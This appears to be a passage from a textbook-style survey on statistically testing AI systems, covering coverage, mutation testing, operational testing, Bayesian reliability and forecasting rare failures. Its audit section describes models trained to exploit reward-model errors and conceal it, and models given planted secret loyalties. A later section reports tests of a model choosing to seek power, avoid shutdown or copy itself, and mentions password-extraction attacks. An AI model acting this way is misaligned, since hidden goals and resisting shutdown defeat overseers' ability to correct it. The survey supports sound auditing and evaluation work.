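For language models, the corresponding question is whether benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare models, resemble what people ask. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information. They looked for benchmarks that tested each use and found significant gaps.

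Six broad categories make coverage easy to overstate. A benchmark of news summaries would count as covering summarization even though it contained no medical records or legal contracts. Finer categories would reveal more gaps, and a tester could weight each gap by the number of real conversations that fall into it. But usage logs leave out future users, and people may have stopped asking for things that earlier versions did badly.

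Matching subjects is also not enough to make a benchmark representative. O'Brien cites evidence that reasoning benchmarks often fail to predict how well a system does on real reasoning tasks. She suggests adding conditions that ordinary users create, such as questions whose correct answer is "no", or questions the available documents can't answer.

### When the list leaves something out

Suppose a tester has covered all 720 pairs of levels from the ten four-level factors, but ran every test in English. A colleague points out that customers write in four languages and adds language as an eleventh factor. There are now 880 pairs, and the old suite covers 760 of them. Coverage falls from 100 to 86 per cent, which still looks high although the suite contains no tests in three of the four languages.

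In conventional software, code coverage helps reveal such omissions. NIST explains that a covering array should reach close to 100 per cent of a program's branches if the tester has described the inputs properly, so a lower figure suggests that the description needs revising. If a program handles French addresses separately and no test uses one, the coverage report will show an untested branch. Code coverage provides no such warning for a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code.

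Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which factors matter. Researchers leave one combination out of the training data, train a model from scratch, and check whether it does worse on that combination. For a model that labelled aircraft in satellite images, the hour of day affected both the share of its detections that were correct and the share of aircraft it found. The season affected only the share of aircraft it found, and the maximum camera angle affected neither. The method works only for factors that somebody has thought to record. Testing all 720 pairs would also take 720 training runs, which would be prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

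Learning the factors automatically doesn't solve the problem either. If the training photographs all show daylight, nothing in them would lead the autoencoder to learn a dimension for dusk. Dola and colleagues' filter might even discard a photograph taken at dusk because it looks unlike the training data. The suite could then reach full coverage without including the conditions in which Pei and colleagues' steering network turned into the guardrail.

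### Estimating the chance of something new

Testers can estimate how much they have missed without listing all the possibilities. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds of outcome that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. If 12 kinds of outcome each appeared exactly once in 1,000 independent runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent. Kinds that appeared twice or more do not enter the formula.

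The reasoning depends on symmetry. If the tester's 1,000 runs and the next one are shuffled together, each is equally likely to come last. The last run shows a new kind only if no other run shows that kind. The chance of this is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among the 1,001 runs, divided by 1,001. The tester has seen only 1,000 of the runs, but the number of kinds that appear once among them will usually be about the same.

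Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing, in which software runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) compares the tester to an ecologist who catches animals and wants to know how many species remain unseen. A species might be a branch or path in the program that an input reaches.

If every new type of failure counts as a new kind, the chance that the next run reveals a new type of failure is no higher than the chance that it reveals any new kind. Testers can therefore stop when the estimated chance of finding a new kind falls below a level they set in advance, even without a complete list of what to cover.

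The estimate requires independent runs. If a tester ran every prompt twice on a model that always repeated its answers, every kind would appear at least twice, and the estimate would be zero no matter how many kinds remained unseen. Near-identical prompts cause a milder form of this problem.

An estimate also applies only while the source of the inputs and the model stay the same. One based on customers' questions in March doesn't apply after the company opens the service to schoolchildren, or after the provider replaces the model.

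Finally, testers must agree on what counts as a kind of answer. If every differently worded answer is a new kind, nearly all long answers will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. If the only kinds are "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and both have appeared several times, the estimate will be zero. A useful classification might distinguish a wrong dosage from an invented reference, but a person or a judge model would have to apply it consistently. A judge that mislabels a few ordinary answers as new kinds of failure will raise the estimate.

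Even when these assumptions hold, the result is approximate. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 kinds seen once instead of 12. An estimate of zero also doesn't prove that nothing is left to find, because an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.

Attackers deliberately violate the assumptions. They look for unusual inputs, learn from each refusal and repeat whatever works, so their attempts are neither independent nor from the same source as the test inputs. An estimate of 1.2 per cent from ordinary questions therefore puts no limit on what a determined attacker will find. Many fuzzers also adapt, because they keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that classical estimates substantially understated the remaining risk for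 such fuzzers.

### Planting faults in a network

Mutation testing measures directly whether a suite catches faults. A tester runs the suite on a set of mutants, the deliberately faulty copies that Inozemtseva and Holmes also used. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result than it does on the original:

mutation score = (mutants killed) / (mutants that differ in behaviour from the original)

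The two-neuron network that returns its input is an example. It computes a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = 1 and b = −1. A tester makes four mutants by reversing the sign of a, reversing the sign of b, setting a to zero and setting b to zero. A single test with x = 3 kills both mutants of a but neither mutant of b, so the score is 50 per cent. Adding a test with x = −2 kills the other two. Unlike code coverage, the mutation score shows that the suite needs a negative input as well as a positive one.

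Larger networks make this harder. Training the same network twice usually gives slightly different results, so a single changed answer may not be due to the planted fault. The tester may need to train several copies with the fault and several without, then check statistically whether the two groups differ. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many stored numbers but no outputs.

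Early methods such as *DeepMutation* included random changes to the parameters of a trained network. The usual objection is that real defects don't resemble these changes. Random noise tends to make a network slightly worse at everything, and almost any large test set will detect that if the noise is strong enough. A more realistic defect affects one kind of input, such as photographs taken at dusk, and leaves most answers unchanged. A suite could therefore detect every mutant made with random noise and still contain no photographs taken at dusk.

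Dola and colleagues discuss a later method, DeepCrime, which plants faults based on an analysis of mistakes developers can make when building such systems, such as wrong labels in the training data or an unsuitable training setting. They consider these faults potentially closer to real ones than the changes used by *DeepMutation*. They also found that input coverage could add much more variety to the testing, so a good mutation score doesn't make input coverage unnecessary.

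A team can also use planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose it plants 20 faults, and testers who don't know about them find 16, along with 8 natural faults. If both types are equally easy to find, the testers have also found about 80 per cent of the natural faults, so the program had about 10 and about two are left. If natural faults are harder to find, more than two are left.

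### Auditing models with a planted flaw

Researchers can test human auditors in the same way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They invented about fifty errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The language model also learned to exploit some errors that it had only read about.

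Three of the teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They used several methods, including interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside the model. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

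An audit's power is the probability that it will find a flaw that is present, and it can be estimated from the share of planted flaws the audit finds. Three of the four teams found the flaw, but all four examined the same model. Their 75 per cent success rate is therefore some evidence of how teams vary in finding that flaw, but very little evidence of how often they would find others.

Estimating an audit's power requires testing it on many different flaws. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours of 14 types, including excessive deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent does the auditing, which makes it practical to repeat the audit with different tools. The agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, so testing a tool separately doesn't establish the power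 of the whole audit.

An audit also needs many trials to estimate its power precisely. If it finds 8 of 10 planted flaws, the estimate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. With 80 per cent power, it will pass 920 models, of which 20 (2.2 per cent) are flawed, compared with 56 of 956 (5.9 per cent) if its power is 44 per cent. Real audits can raise false alarms, so auditors should also examine some models without planted flaws, without knowing which ones they are.

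These calculations assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful. Researchers plant flaws that they have already thought of and can describe in a sentence, while a natural flaw may be vague or have several causes. The method of planting can also leave clues. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the training data contained documents about the errors that the model exploited. In *AuditBench*, the agent found behaviours planted through documents more easily than those planted through example conversations. Further training not to confess made the flaws harder to find.

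Using several planting methods would at least show how much the estimated power varies between them. Auditors who do not know what users found could also examine older models whose flaws emerged only after release. Nobody designed those flaws for an experiment, but they would still be a biased sample because users had to notice them.

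## Estimating a failure rate from sampled use

Testers can estimate how often a model fails in use with a method software engineers call operational testing. They draw queries at random from the operational profile, run the model once on each, and have an oracle judge the answers. They don't need to see the code, count neurons, or plant faults. Unlike coverage, the failure rate they estimate is a probability, the chance that the model fails on a query drawn from the profile. For a language model, that chance depends on both which query is drawn and which answer the model samples.

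### What a clean run supports

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, treat each input as an independent trial with the same probability of failure, p. The chance of exactly k failures in n inputs is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

and the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p at 95 per cent confidence, testers need a run so long that a model with that rate would get through it without a failure only 5 per cent of the time:

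(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

n ≈ 3 / p

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, and supporting a claim of fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million. Supporting the claim that a model gives a wrong dosage in fewer than one answer in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

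The formula does not include the size of the model or the number of possible prompts. But according to Bloomfield and Rushby, a test is valid only if the operational profile is accurate, the tests are a random sample from it, the test equipment reproduces the real environment, the oracle is correct, and the future resembles the past. Using the system haphazardly for a while does not produce a random sample from the operational profile.

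The tests must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures could produce dangerously optimistic claims. For example, if 3,000 test queries consist of 300 questions, each phrased ten ways, and the model treats all ten alike, the testers have only 300 independent tests. A run with no failures then rules out a failure rate of one in 100, but not one in 1,000.

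### What changes after a failure

If testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need a run in which a model with failure rate p would fail at most once only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/p, so the claim of one in 1,000 now takes about 4,700 tests. Tolerating two failures takes 6.3/p, or 6,300.

Testers have to choose the number of tests before they start. Suppose they plan 3,000 tests, see one failure, and extend the run to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass. It has about a 5 per cent chance of no failures in the first 3,000 tests, and about a 2.7 per cent chance of one failure in those tests and none in the extension. Its total chance of passing is therefore nearly 8 per cent, which lowers the testers' confidence from 95 per cent to about 92.

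Developers usually want to fix a failure, but the fix gives them a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be another long run without failures. This concern is even stronger for a neural network, because further training can change parameters that affect every answer.

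Testers should also record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. The paper shows that an assessor who has only the number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even while trying to use the data cautiously. Similarly, a single failure rate for a medical chatbot would not distinguish refusing a harmless question from recommending a fatal dose.

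### Rates too low to measure

The number of tests becomes impossible for the most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a system should conclude after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives only even odds of another thousand. This is consistent with the 95 per cent bound, because n tests without a failure only just rule out a rate of 3/n, and that rate would produce about three failures in the next n tests.

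For aircraft, regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support such a rate. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century. A billion hours without a failure would give only even odds of another billion, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli had earlier calculated a similar figure in a different way. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running ten copies would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure.

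Fixing faults as they are found doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to start by finding the ones that cause failures most often. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6, from 289 to 1,054 units, but only after total testing time had increased nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

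According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most critical level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Language models are easier to test in one respect. An autopilot has to fly for an hour to produce an hour of evidence, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. If each answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can produce 3 million answers in a little over eight hours. Judging the answers takes much longer, since at a minute per answer, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to get through them.

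### What prior knowledge adds

Aircraft software still gets approved because engineers know more about it than its test results. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines that knowledge with testing. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, which is called a prior, and then updates it with the test results. Few people could justify such a detailed prior. In CBI, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

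Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a single belief, the probability P that the software has no faults. They prove that the worst case gives all the remaining probability to one failure rate q. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m uses will also be free of failures is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

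and the assessor chooses the q that makes this as small as possible. If q were large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If q were tiny, the software would probably survive the future uses too. The worst value lies in between.

For example, suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the software has no faults, and it has passed 1,000 tests. The worst case for the next 10,000 uses is a failure rate of about one in 4,100. Software with that failure rate would pass the 1,000 tests 78 per cent of the time, but would complete the next 10,000 uses without failure only 9 per cent of the time. After the tests, the probability that the software is faulty has fallen from 5 to about 4 per cent, and the chance of 10,000 uses without a failure is at least 96 per cent.

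The table gives the results for other priors. Its top row uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who knows nothing else, and the other rows give the worst case under CBI.

| Prior probability of no faults | Next n/10 uses | Next n uses | Next 10n uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other knowledge | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 78% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |
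| 95% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

This is why Bloomfield and Rushby say that, if an assessor is already 95 per cent confident that software has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Most of that likelihood comes from the prior confidence, since software that is 95 per cent likely to have no faults is already at least 95 per cent likely to survive any number of uses. Testing raises this only to 96 per cent for the next 10n hours. It matters more if the assessor is wrong and the software does have faults, because it makes a high failure rate unlikely.

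Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning to justify putting a system into service gradually. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start. If the first year passes without a failure, those hours are evidence for allowing a larger fleet in the second. They accept that early passengers face a greater risk, but argue that the strong prior keeps that risk acceptably low.

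A failure can lower a CBI prediction much more than it lowers the classical one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that a failure can limit the prediction permanently. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system's failure rate is at most one in a million, gives 9 per cent to rates between that and one in 10,000, and gives the last 1 per cent to anything worse. In the worst case, all of the 90 per cent falls on a failure rate of exactly zero. A single failure rules out zero, and the lowest rate still possible in that worst case is one in 10,000. The predicted chance of surviving the next 10,000 uses can then never rise above 37 per cent, even after a billion clean tests. This is far too pessimistic, and the assessor can avoid it by stating more detailed beliefs at the start, if there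 is evidence for them.

### Why a neural network gets little help from this

The prior needs supporting evidence, which for conventional software can include proofs, reviews, requirements traced to code, and a design simple enough to understand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) restrict the idea of "possibly perfect" software to sufficiently simple systems. Nobody can inspect a large AI model's billions of parameters and conclude that they probably contain no faults.

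For most models, the probability of having no faults is zero, because developers have already seen them make mistakes. Even a narrower claim, such as that a language model never recommends a fatal dose, can't be assumed, because the formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless other software removes the unlikely tokens or checks the answer, the model could in principle produce any text. An assessor therefore needs to know how small the probability of a fatal recommendation is, and can't currently find that out by reading the parameters.

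Strigini and Povyakalo allow for software that is almost free of faults, with a failure rate close enough to zero to make no practical difference. An assessor of a neural network could make the same allowance, but would still need evidence that the rate is that low. A developer's record offers only modest evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products of a process met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes out of ten. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful when each model is larger than the last and trained differently. It also assumes that somebody knows the earlier models met the target.

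*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing partial prior knowledge from the development process and from methods for verifying neural networks. This could help for small networks with a narrow task. Without such evidence for a large language model, the assessor remains near the top of the table, where n successful tests give little assurance about the next 10n uses.

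### Error bars for model evaluations

Most evaluations of language models involve a few hundred or a few thousand questions and failure rates of several per cent or more. Evaluators can then estimate the rate itself and give a margin of error. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 90 per cent on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. On 100 questions the margin is 5.9 points, so another model's score of 93 per cent would be only weak evidence that it is better.

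The formula is unreliable for small test sets with extreme scores. For a model that answers all 30 questions correctly, it gives a margin of zero. The zero-failure bound more sensibly implies that the true success rate is probably above 90 per cent.

**Clustered questions.** Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as ten about the same document. A model that misunderstands the document may get all ten wrong. If each group has m questions and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance of the score increases by a factor of

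1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. A thousand questions then carry as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the margin of error on a score of 90 per cent grows from 1.9 to 4.4 points.

Evaluators who don't know the correlation can estimate the margin with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of office-work agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates its intervals from 5,000 samples, each made by drawing 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and including every case that came from the chosen tasks. Drawing individual cases would have treated variants of one task as independent evidence.

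Running each question several times reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty about whether the questions are typical. Suppose a model passes half of all possible questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, for an average of 70 per cent. A test that happens to include more questions from the first half will tend to overestimate that average, however many times each question is run.

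| Test | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, one answer each | 9.0 |
| 100 questions, ten answers each | 4.7 |
| 1,000 questions, one answer each | 2.8 |

The last two tests both use 1,000 answers, but asking new questions reduces uncertainty more than repeating old ones. An evaluator who treated ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results would report a margin of error of 2.8 points, when the correct margin for a claim about all questions of that kind is 4.7. If the claim concerns only those 100 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty and the margin is 2.6 points.

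NIST addressed these problems in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends explicit statistical models, including generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the evaluator estimates both from the results. This separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers, and identifies unusually hard questions, some of which may have a wrong answer key. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST was responding to evaluations that mix up different measures of performance or don't quantify their uncertainty properly. NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated evaluations of language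 models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives researchers' views on that draft.

Failure rates estimated from real use also need wider margins of error than simple formulas give, because failures tend to come in bursts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 times when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Under the usual assumption that events are independent, Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by 2.1 per cent a month, with a margin of 2.2 points. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if events were independent. Allowing for this widened the margin to 3.1 points, and the apparent improvement could easily have been chance. They also found that the companies ranked differently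 by number of events than by events per mile. Reports of AI incidents rarely include the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the oracle is right. For free-form answers the oracle is often a judge model, and its mistakes can swamp a low failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers. The judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable answers. In a million answers, the results would be:

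| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable answers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

About 99 out of every 100 flags are false. A tester who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 1 per cent, a hundred times the true figure.

Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. Let s be the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will flag a share r of all answers, where

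r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, r is 1.0089 per cent, and the formula returns the correct rate of one in 10,000.

The correction works well when failures are much more common than false flags. When failures are rare, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f greatly distorts the estimate. If the tester believed that f was 0.95 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate would be 6.6 failures in 10,000, and at 1.05 per cent it would be negative.

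Measuring f precisely enough would defeat the purpose of using a judge. People would have to check about 15 million acceptable answers to estimate f to within 0.005 percentage points, which is half the true failure rate. They could estimate the failure rate to the same precision without the judge by checking about 150,000 ordinary answers.

A better plan is for people to review only the flagged answers. In the example, they would check about 10,000 answers instead of a million and confirm 90 failures. This removes the false flags but doesn't find the ten failures that the judge missed. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 unflagged answers is a failure, people would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no failures.

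Missed failures also weaken the evidence from a test in which the judge flags nothing. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 3,000 answers without a flag rule out only failure rates above one in 500, instead of one in 1,000. The judge's error rates may also differ between the answers used to measure them and the answers in the test. If the judge is wrong about the same things as the model, it will miss the failures that result.

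Sometimes even people can't establish the right answer. In Salako and Muhammad's study of driving monitors, when a car brakes and stops safely, the assessor can't directly observe whether it needed to brake and has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't. Their calculations assume that the resulting labels are correct. Similarly, someone who follows a chatbot's advice to see a doctor doesn't find out what would have happened without that advice.

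### Operational testing of language models

Because checking answers is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. A model's own uncertainty can help. Suppose a model is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and gets half of these wrong, while it is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Its overall failure rate is 9.5 per cent, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 19 failures. A tester who takes 100 inputs from each group will find about 55. Those 55 would suggest a rate of 27.5 per cent, but weighting each group by its real size gives the right figure:

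0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so weighted sampling hardly improves the estimate, though it finds nearly three times as many failures for developers to study.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) found much the same in practice. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They compared seven ways of choosing which reviews to check, using samples of 50 to 800 reviews, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Every review was already correctly labelled, so they could compare the estimates with the model's true accuracy, which was 89 to 92 per cent depending on the dataset.

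With 200 tests, simple random sampling estimated accuracy about as well as most of the more elaborate methods, and it was among the best on the largest dataset. Some of those methods found many more failures than random sampling, but others found about as many or fewer. A method that favoured reviews on which the model had low confidence found 75 to 85 failures on average, compared with 17 to 22 for random sampling.

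The largest dataset had 50,000 reviews, so checking 200 of them is 0.4 per cent of the work of checking them all. Most of this reduction comes from ordinary random sampling, as in an opinion poll. The resulting estimate has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points with 200 reviews, or 2.2 with 800.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. DistilBERT chose between two labels, so checking an answer was easy and the model's confidence was a single number. A chatbot may write a page in which every token is probable but the conclusion is wrong. The reviews also came from standard datasets, not from the queries of a real service. DistilBERT failed on about one review in ten, whereas if a model fails once in 10,000 queries, a random sample of 200 will contain no failures 98 per cent of the time. The tester will then usually have to estimate the failure rate from something other than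 observed failures.

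## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A language model's answers vary randomly, so a single passed test is weak evidence. But this randomness also lets testers measure a query's elicitation probability, p (the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour), even when no test has failed. Two queries may both have passed every test even though p is one in a trillion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. The second is a near miss, and testers can use near misses to forecast failures they have never seen, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

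Testers who can read the model's token probabilities can measure a small p directly. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If a harmful answer has five tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the model will give that answer about once in 3,000 attempts. Testers can calculate this with one forward pass, whereas they would usually need to sample thousands of answers to see the harmful one once.

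### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be when a model meets far more queries in use than in testing. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They first convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

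ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability p of one in a million has a score ψ of −2.63, and a p of one half has a score of 0.37. Any score, including an extrapolated one, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1 through the formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

They then look at the survival function S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and 10/1,000 at the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of S over the ten highest scores:

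log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To extrapolate, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S is 1/n at that score, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues' paper prints this last formula with −b instead of +b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. A follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), gives the correct version.

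For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the worst has a p of one in a thousand and the tenth worst has a p of about one in a million. The value of −log p has then halved, from 13.8 to 6.9, as the number of queries rose tenfold from 100 to 1,000. A straight line means that it will keep halving:

| Queries | −log p | Score | p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
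| 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | −1.24 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

Here a is −3.32 and b is −13.33. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, and the formula gives the score of −0.55 in the last row, which corresponds to a p of 18 per cent. With the misprinted sign, the score would be 7.48 and p would be 99.9 per cent.

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour nearly a fifth of the time. The same line can answer other questions. It implies that about one query in two million will produce the behaviour at least half the time. It also gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when users ask each query once:

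1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 queries this comes to about 75 per cent, much higher than the 18 per cent for the worst query alone, because the risks from many moderately risky queries add up.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest of many independent random numbers tends to follow one of three types of distribution, as long as the distribution the numbers come from meets fairly general conditions. For one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival function approaches a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues offer only an analogy to support the idea that elicitation scores belong to this type. Training a model for longer reduces its error along a predictable curve, and they suggest that trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation. The case for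 the method therefore depends mainly on how well it predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four models (two versions of Claude and their base models) would reply with one particular sentence of instructions. They then made forecasts from small sets of queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets.

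Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72 per cent of the time over all combinations of sizes. Only 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. When a bell curve was fitted to all the scores (a log-normal fit, in terms of −log p) instead of a line to the top ten, 72 per cent were too low. The bell curve mostly reflects ordinary queries, which are poor evidence about the worst ones.

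The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide whether a risk needs attention before release, but not to claim that p will stay below a precise limit.

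A fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in testing. These forecasts were easier to make because they covered at most 10,000 queries and because sampling a few hundred answers can only measure fairly large probabilities.

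The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecast for the system prompt most likely to produce such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, while the bell-curve forecast was off by 12. When the test set contained no system prompt that made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

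### Bends in the tail and missing kinds of query

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test set contains the kinds of queries that give the worst results in use. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out what happens when either assumption fails.

If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend. If a dangerous kind of query is missing from the test set, the forecast will tend to be too low. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the prompts are attempts to make a model reveal a secret password. About 0.3 per cent of them are much stronger attacks than the others, so a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these. The fitted line then describes only the weaker attacks. Even if both assumptions held, some error would remain because the test queries are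 a random sample. With ten points and the usual way of placing them on the graph, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why only a third of their forecasts were too low.

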